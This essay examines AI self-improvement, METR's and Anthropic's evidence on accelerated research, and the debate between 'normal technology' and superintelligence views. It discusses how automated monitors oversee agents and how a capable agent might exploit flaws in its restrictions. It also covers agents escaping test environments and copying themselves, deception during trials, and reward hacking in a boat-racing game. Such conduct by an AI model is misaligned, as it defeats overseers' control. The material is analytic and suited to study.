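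Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, uses a similar scale from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 no people take part.

Computers have helped design computers for decades. Software arranges the billions of transistors on a modern chip, and that software runs on chips that earlier software helped arrange. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, records that some people see AI research tools as a "mundane extension" of existing software. It also warns that highly automated AI research could cause a major strategic surprise.

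People have long used existing technology to design the next generation of it, but with AI, the human share of that work could shrink towards nothing. Chip-design software made engineers far more productive, yet every generation of chips still needed many engineers, and no company can double its engineers every few months.

Under Amdahl's law, the work humans still do limits how much AI can speed up research, so automating the last part of that work brings the largest gains. An AI that did 90 per cent of the research instantly would make the whole process ten times faster, and one that did 99 per cent would make it a hundred times faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

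### When each doubling speeds up the next

A simple model shows when the feedback leads to an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, and its output rises in proportion to the quality of its software. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software quality doubles r times. If r is 1.5, for example, quality is multiplied by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

After each doubling of the software, the AI researchers work twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes six months.

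| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 2.69 times | 2 times | 1.59 times |
| Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.35 times | The same | 0.79 times |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Fourth doubling | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
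| Ten doublings in total | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

When r is 1.5, the doubling times (6 + 4.8 + 3.8 + …) never add up to more than about 29 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model implies that the software would become infinitely good in under two and a half years. That can't happen, so something outside the model, such as a limit on how efficient software can be, would have to stop it. When r is 0.7, improvement never stops but keeps slowing down.

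Progress can still surge when r is below 1. Suppose automation initially makes research eight times faster, so the first doubling takes three weeks instead of six months. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the eighth takes six months again. By then the software has doubled seven times in about 15 months, instead of the 42 it would have taken at the old pace.

Everything else depends on r, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and thought it about 60 per cent likely that full automation would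 squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

If progress has been steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, and another of 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training large models. If research effort still triples, r would be 2.1 under the first estimate and 0.83 under the second. This evidence doesn't justify confidence that an explosion will or won't happen.

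### What limited computing power would do

The simple model also assumes that AI researchers need only think, when they also have to run experiments that use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments.

Suppose labour accounts for a third of research spending and computing for the rest, and the number of chips is fixed. By a standard rule in economics, doubling the labour then raises research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. With r at 1.5, the next doubling of the software needs 1.59 times as much research, but the work goes only 1.26 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

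Eth and Davidson reply that there are ways around this. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could do more. If the compute needed for an experiment halved each time the software became twice as good, research effort would double after all and the explosion would return. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large models. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that a developer with no new chips would gain less than the historical record implies.

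Another obstacle is that training a model from scratch takes months. With r at 1.5, the tenth doubling would take only about three weeks, so developers would have to improve existing models or train new ones much faster.

More chips would remove some of these limits, and AI could help to design and pay for them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Feedback through chip production should be the slowest, because it requires building factories.

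### How much of the research AI was doing in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and that none of it was fully autonomous. On Epoch AI's scale, a good deal of the research moved within six months from AI as an aid to AI under direction.

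Anthropic used Claude to produce these figures about itself. According to Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, one agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 research tasks, another investigated how people and AI had done them, and a third rated AI's contribution. The index is also a share of tasks, so it could be high for a team that leaves a hundred routine jobs to Claude while its researchers make the one decision that matters.

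OpenAI made a similar claim that month in its post *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

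The best independent test of research under direction gave a less impressive result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

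They rejected both papers. The agent's paper on personas scored two out of six, and the other scored one. But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven expert collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

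The agents failed mainly at judgement. The one studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their papers repeatedly failed automatic review, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, are also the main proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology, although they left the grading to others. A second run of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused the failures. Developers have since released stronger models.

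Kirgis and colleagues also admit they don't know how much of AI development needs this kind of open-ended research. Agents have already beaten expert humans at automatically scored tasks, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. If most progress comes from thousands of such improvements, agents' poor judgement about what to study may not slow it much. Anthropic's tests suggest that this judgement is also improving. When its researchers compared research decisions by people and by Claude, its 2025 models did better half the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

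### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could do a lot of research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if developers hired no more people and bought no more chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

By their estimates, software must become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If r is 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research, so the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

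Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of that period. By the end, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain from each point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

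Self-reports like this are weak evidence. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

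Counting output avoids this problem, but AI may well write longer code than people do. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers got more than twice as much done if the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The newest evidence comes partly from outside Anthropic. For eleven weeks up to the end of October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company, interviewing researchers and analysing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier was lower, at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential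 RSI in 2027*.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

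The doubling is best treated as provisional. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the evidence.

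Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people developed to work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Even if the doubling is real, it could be a single step up, after which progress continues steadily at the new rate. An explosion would need the rate to keep rising, and the strongest hint that it might is another self-report. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' reasoning, a doubling like that would pass the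 15 per cent mark if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. The figure suggests that the loop is getting stronger but doesn't show that it has closed, because it comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and a researcher who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments.

### A difference in kind or in pace

As long as AI helps with research or does it under human direction, self-improvement changes the pace of progress, but people still decide what to build. The Decoder reports that Anthropic places itself on this path and imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. The danger in such a company would come from the 100 people who direct the AI.

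Human direction can become a formality, however. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. Out of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person, according to Mint. People at Anthropic are still in charge in the sense that they can stop the agents and change their instructions, but they see almost nothing of what the agents do.

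AI that did AI research alone would be something new, because every earlier technology stopped improving without engineers. This is the best argument that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, but doing research alone doesn't give AI interests of its own. A fully automated laboratory instructed to make training cheaper might do that and then stop.

The laboratory would lack people in a position to notice when something had gone wrong. Suppose each new generation of models has a 2 per cent chance of picking up an unwanted goal that nobody detects and that later generations inherit. The chance of this happening within 30 generations is 45 per cent. At one generation a year, people would have decades to find better ways of checking. If a new generation arrived every few weeks, people would have only a year or two and would have to rely on AI to do the checking.

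AI might also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. An AI that was superhuman at making AI more efficient might be no better than before at running a company or winning an argument. That would make a sudden loss of control less likely, though skill with software is also what an AI would need to break into computers.

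The human share of the work can fall from most to none without any obvious moment when AI stops being a tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be a sudden jump in ability. On the evidence up to November 2026, self-improvement is a difference in pace that could become a difference in kind. Pace matters a great deal to Buterin's argument because it determines how long people have to correct their mistakes. Anthropic estimates that during METR's eleven-week assessment, it made as much progress as would have taken about five months at the old rate.

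Buterin's soft pause would work better here than against an AI hiding on household devices. Doing experiments, training models and running thousands of AI researchers all require industrial hardware, so a pause would slow every part of the loop. It would not undo the software improvements developers had already made, and those improvements would let the chips do more when the pause ended.

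## The view that AI is a normal technology

Faster AI research gives people less time to correct their mistakes only if its results reach the world just as quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the results will arrive more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that AI is a normal technology. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so they expect AI to matter a great deal. But they reject treating AI as "a separate species", which is close to how Buterin describes it.

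"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool today, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future while its effects spread over decades, and argues that people should treat it as one and stay in control of it. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others. Buterin's position in 2025 was roughly that AI is a tool and that people ought to keep it one, but that they might fail.

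The prescription also makes the prediction harder to test. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human and political choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If AI did escape human control, their prediction would be wrong, but they could fairly say that people had ignored their advice.

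*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, over the next few decades, to take over much of what people do. The two partly agree, writing that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title but would not have told readers that they were arguing against treating AI as an exception.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often run together when they talk about AI progress:

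- **Invention** is the development of new methods, such as language models.
- **Innovation** is the development of products that use those methods.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person or firm to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, laws and habits.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from programming. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Extreme personalisation of software would come later, once people had adapted to what the editor made possible.

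Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning a long shaft, and the machines had to stand where the shaft could drive them. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole building around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Firms had to learn how to do this by experiment, and better motors would not have removed that need.

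Diffusion is slower still where mistakes can kill people. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it sometimes flagged cases that a doctor had already noticed. Safety concerns also slowed self-driving cars. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing itself, but carmakers took more than two decades to expand their testing because they could go only as far as each stage proved safe.

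If diffusion is the slow part, faster research changes much less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if developers could speed up the development of AI methods without limit, because both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. This is more convincing about the economy than about loss of control, since AI agents have broken out of test environments, and a model that does that can cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it.

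### Who has to adopt AI for it to be dangerous

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the most cautious users of AI, and that the least cautious ones determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may spend months choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can immediately ask a chatbot what is wrong with a treatment plan. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

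Narayanan and Kapoor reply that one can learn little from such figures about how much people use AI or what they use it for. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

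These numbers are from 2024 and 2025, and use has grown since, but the disagreement is also about whose adoption matters. Alexander's scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. If an AI company uses its own models to build a superintelligence, it hardly matters that hospitals still use old software.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander accepts that diffusion is very hard. He estimates that once AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, there is an even chance that it will actually be doing half of them within ten years. But he also gives an even chance that AI will be smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of the same point. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. These estimates are guesses, but they show that someone can concede most of the argument about diffusion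 and still be worried.

Average adoption is the right measure for AI's effect on wages and economic growth, but the risk of losing control of AI depends on the least careful organisation among those capable of adopting it.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how people compare AI with human minds. They don't think different species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and they argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today can alter the climate, and their distant ancestors could not. The two are biologically similar, so the difference comes from knowledge and tools. In their view, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, and AI is one more tool that adds to what people can do.

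This directly challenges Buterin's comparison with monkeys. If humans surpassed other animals by using tools, a better tool should put humans further ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. They make an exception for contests like chess, where a human partner can rarely improve on the machine's move, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that requires speed, and people remain in charge of the plant.

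Alexander answers the point about definitions with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on how you measure, but a jumbo jet is larger by any measure. Similarly, he thinks, it may be unclear whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew.

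The parody is effective against the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't address the claim about tools, which has a different weakness. A manager and her AI together can hardly do worse than the AI alone, because she can match it by accepting everything it recommends. But if she does that, she controls nothing. The comparison also assumes that her AI is trying to help her, the very thing that people who fear misalignment doubt.

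### Stopping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a two-step argument in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to people losing control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they think people have to prevent one of these steps. In their view, those who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough AI will become powerful, and so work on alignment in the hope that it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

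People who view AI as a normal technology draw their methods for controlling it from computer security and fields such as aircraft engineering. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has permission to pay suppliers on a list but not to add names to it, a restriction security engineers call "least privilege". Monitoring software alerts an employee when payments depart from the usual pattern, and a circuit breaker stops all payments once they pass a daily total. If the software malfunctions, it holds the money instead of sending it, and the bank can reverse any payment within 24 hours. The company can use these safeguards without knowing what goals the agent has, or whether it has any.

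Like Gwern, they doubt that systems requiring human approval of every step can remain competitive. They predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI in less exhausting ways, much as factory workers moved from physical labour to minding machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as the main defence partly because harm depends on facts a model may not have. A criminal who wants to steal an employee's password might ask a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the criminal's software connects it to the theft. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training catch the fraud later, whoever wrote the email. They would rely mainly on the same kind of defence against a misaligned AI.

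Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a handful of companies in one industry is weak evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies arguably neglected the harm their recommendation algorithms might do, and neither markets nor regulators stopped them, because the cause of that harm is much harder to prove than the cause of a car crash.

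They also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. Competition is fiercest there, and Buterin thinks it is where a disaster is most likely. Alexander adds that the American armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, so military rivalry may affect how governments treat the whole industry.

Alexander's main objection to the rest of the plan is that he expects permissions and monitoring, which he accepts are valuable while AI is near human level, to fail against anything much cleverer. He draws on a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, will get your data if it wants it. Intelligence services know this about one another, so besides securing their computers they try to make sure that their own staff are loyal. Alexander thinks alignment does for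 AI what loyalty does for staff.

The disagreement is about whether an AI can become more capable without gaining power. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software can also find them in the software that restricts it, and so gain access that nobody decided to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can run the same kind of AI on their own systems first and repair the flaws it finds. Defenders can also inspect the internals of the AI they are guarding against and layer several defences. This plan is reasonable for the agents companies use today, but it becomes less secure as agents get better at hacking, especially if the AI that checks the defences has the same faults as the AI they contain.

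### An AI that escapes

An agent that had escaped onto other people's computers would not be limited by any permissions its owner had set. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this case only briefly. They accept that a failure at a fairly obscure company might let an agent escape, copy itself and cause a catastrophe. They class this as a misalignment risk, and they consider misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss.

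One of their reasons is that organisations give AI important work only after it has done well at unimportant work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might behave well during these trials and badly afterwards, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for and AI can help detect.

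Alexander replies with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update in July 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions once it was back. People evidently don't always require a system to behave well in small tasks before they rely on it for larger ones, although nobody had put Grok in charge of anything very dangerous.

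Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if its true level could be zero and research might settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold and more observation won't remove it. Alexander doubts that the distinction is so clear. Forecasters on the website Metaculus disagree widely about nuclear war too. A quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. He also recalls people in early 2020 who dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic would require several things that nobody had yet proved.

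The asteroid is an odd example for playing down a risk, because astronomers responded to the 2 per cent risk by studying YR4 more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research into AI risks, but they don't want governments to restrict AI before that research has produced results.

If an agent did escape, people who hold this view would rely on secure computers, protected infrastructure and the other defences that society needs against criminals anyway. The clean-up of ordinary worms such as Mirai lends this approach some support. The approach is weaker if the agent copies itself inside its developer's own data centre, where those defences don't apply.

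### Testing their predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions follow from the view that people already perform nearly as well as possible in these areas, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance.

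An example shows what that means for forecasting. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really does have a 70 per cent chance of happening:

- **A forecaster who says 70 per cent** can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
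- **A forecaster who says 60 per cent** can expect 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

Without information that changes the odds, no forecaster can score better than 0.21 on average, and being wrong by ten percentage points worsens the average score by only 0.01. It would take roughly 340 independent events like this one to distinguish a gap that small clearly from luck. The prediction therefore depends a good deal on what counts as "meaningfully".

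Alexander sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that a small group of "superforecasters" did much better than earlier experts, and teams and better methods have since improved on individual superforecasters. Somebody writing in 1980 could have mistaken the best pundits for the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed limit or a biological one. They argue that better polls allow better forecasts, but people can use the polls as well as AI can, and enormous amounts of calculation don't help in forecasting the way they do in chess.

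A fair test would compare AI with a team of trained forecasters, equipped with tools, on geopolitical questions. Beating most individuals in an open tournament would not meet this standard, and neither would winning on questions about share prices. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing comparison called ForecastBench, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model, but it projected that models would match them around late 2026. Models have improved since then, so the October result is weak evidence of how the two compare now. Matching superforecasters would not refute the prediction, because AI would have to do clearly better. ForecastBench also covers many subjects besides geopolitics.

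The evidence on persuasion fits their view less well. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Debaters and canvassers are trained humans, so the study compares AI with the right people. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and they often give to charity gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in 2025, when they criticised an earlier study that asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Their prediction, read literally, still holds. A closer test would measure whether AI could talk people into handing over a password or buying insurance they didn't need, but researchers would have to run it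 with great care.

The reason behind the prediction looks weaker than the prediction itself. If expert humans were already near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have been able to raise nearly three times as much. Someone could still argue that no amount of skill will persuade people to act against their self-interest, but that is a different argument, and successful fraud is evidence against it. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will be much easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An agent that can't exceed its permissions might persuade an employee to extend them.

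### Creatures and tools

Other critics object mainly to calling AI a tool, and less to the timetable. In an October 2025 talk, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be furniture and clothes when he turned on the light. He said AI is different because when people turn on the light, they find real creatures.

Clark and the normal technology essay both discuss an old experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle one spot forever, hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Clark sees a system pursuing a goal its makers never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents designed this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The AI was harmless mainly because it could do nothing outside the game,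 which supports limiting an AI's permissions whether or not one calls it a creature.

In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* about a class of technology that "has never existed before" and that might arrive within two years. He thought slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it together, but he saw no such agreement. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes a milder complaint, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the normal-technology essay remains popular mainly because people, oliviahelens included, would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it has no bearing on whether the view is correct.

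Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their most useful reply to critics with three of those critics, Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

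Much of the argument about what AI is therefore concerns what people will build and when. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can create it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

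Everyone who signed also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI must not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Signatories who regard AI as a tool can consistently support such strict precautions, just as someone can want a guard on a chainsaw.

They wrote in their joint statement that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods, but less than a year later, the agents in Kapoor and Narayanan's study did all the engineering in six-day research projects. The agents' poor judgement still fits the statement's broader view that when one part of a job is automated, people are still needed for another.

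Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what would change their minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They doubt that even that would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws or a shortage of real-world data. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and his summary of the lecture names recursive self-improvement as one possible cause.

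### Comparison with d/acc

The normal technology view and d/acc recommend many of the same things, although one denies the AI exception and the other asserts it.

| | d/acc | Normal technology view |
|---|---|---|
| The record of past technology | A good guide to most technology, but not to advanced AI | A good guide to AI too, unless specific evidence shows otherwise |
| Whether AI could become an actor | Yes, if somebody builds it that way | Not in the foreseeable future, and people can prevent it |
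| Protection against disaster | Defensive technology, such as secure software and clean indoor air | Resilience, including secure software, early warnings and strong institutions |
| Concentrated power | A central danger, so spread control widely | A central danger, so encourage competition and, cautiously, open models |
| Legal liability | Useful, mainly for users | Useful, but it is hard to prove causes and the threat of lawsuits may deter developers |
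| Drastic measures | Prepare them in case they are needed | Avoid them, but be ready to change course |

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Buterin's defensive technologies also do this. For example, clean indoor air makes a city safer from a plague, whether a terrorist or an AI released it or it spread from bats. This agreement is very useful in practice because governments could act on it without first deciding what AI is.

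Both sides also face a tension in their support for decentralisation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Concentrating AI in a few hands would have the opposite effect. They compare the danger of relying on a few models to that of Microsoft Windows' dominance in the early 2000s, which allowed a single worm to infect a huge number of computers. Buterin has the same two fears but gives much more weight to the possibility of a superintelligence.

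The two views differ most clearly over measures like Buterin's soft pause. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences for powerful models, bans on open models and export controls. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that enforcement would become increasingly draconian as training gets cheaper, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In May 2026 they replied to a commentator who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but thought its emergent abilities justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes the drawbacks of such measures and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. The Berkman Klein Center's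 piece of the same title (2026) quotes their conclusion that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important".

The soft pause avoids some of these objections because it would not reserve AI for a favoured few and would burden only manufacturers until someone used it. But the belief that would justify using it is extremely controversial.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are stronger against a pause than against the ability to pause. They advise governments to become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently from how the two expect. That preparation would be of little use without a way to slow AI quickly. They could reply that once such a mechanism exists, there will always be a temptation to misuse it.

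It is also unclear how governments would know when to change course. Narayanan speaks of a discontinuity, but Alexander points out that there is none in his own forecast of an intelligence explosion, which follows a smooth curve that becomes very steep. If Alexander is right about the shape of the curve, a government waiting for a sudden jump would never see one.

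## What AI agents did from 2024 to 2026

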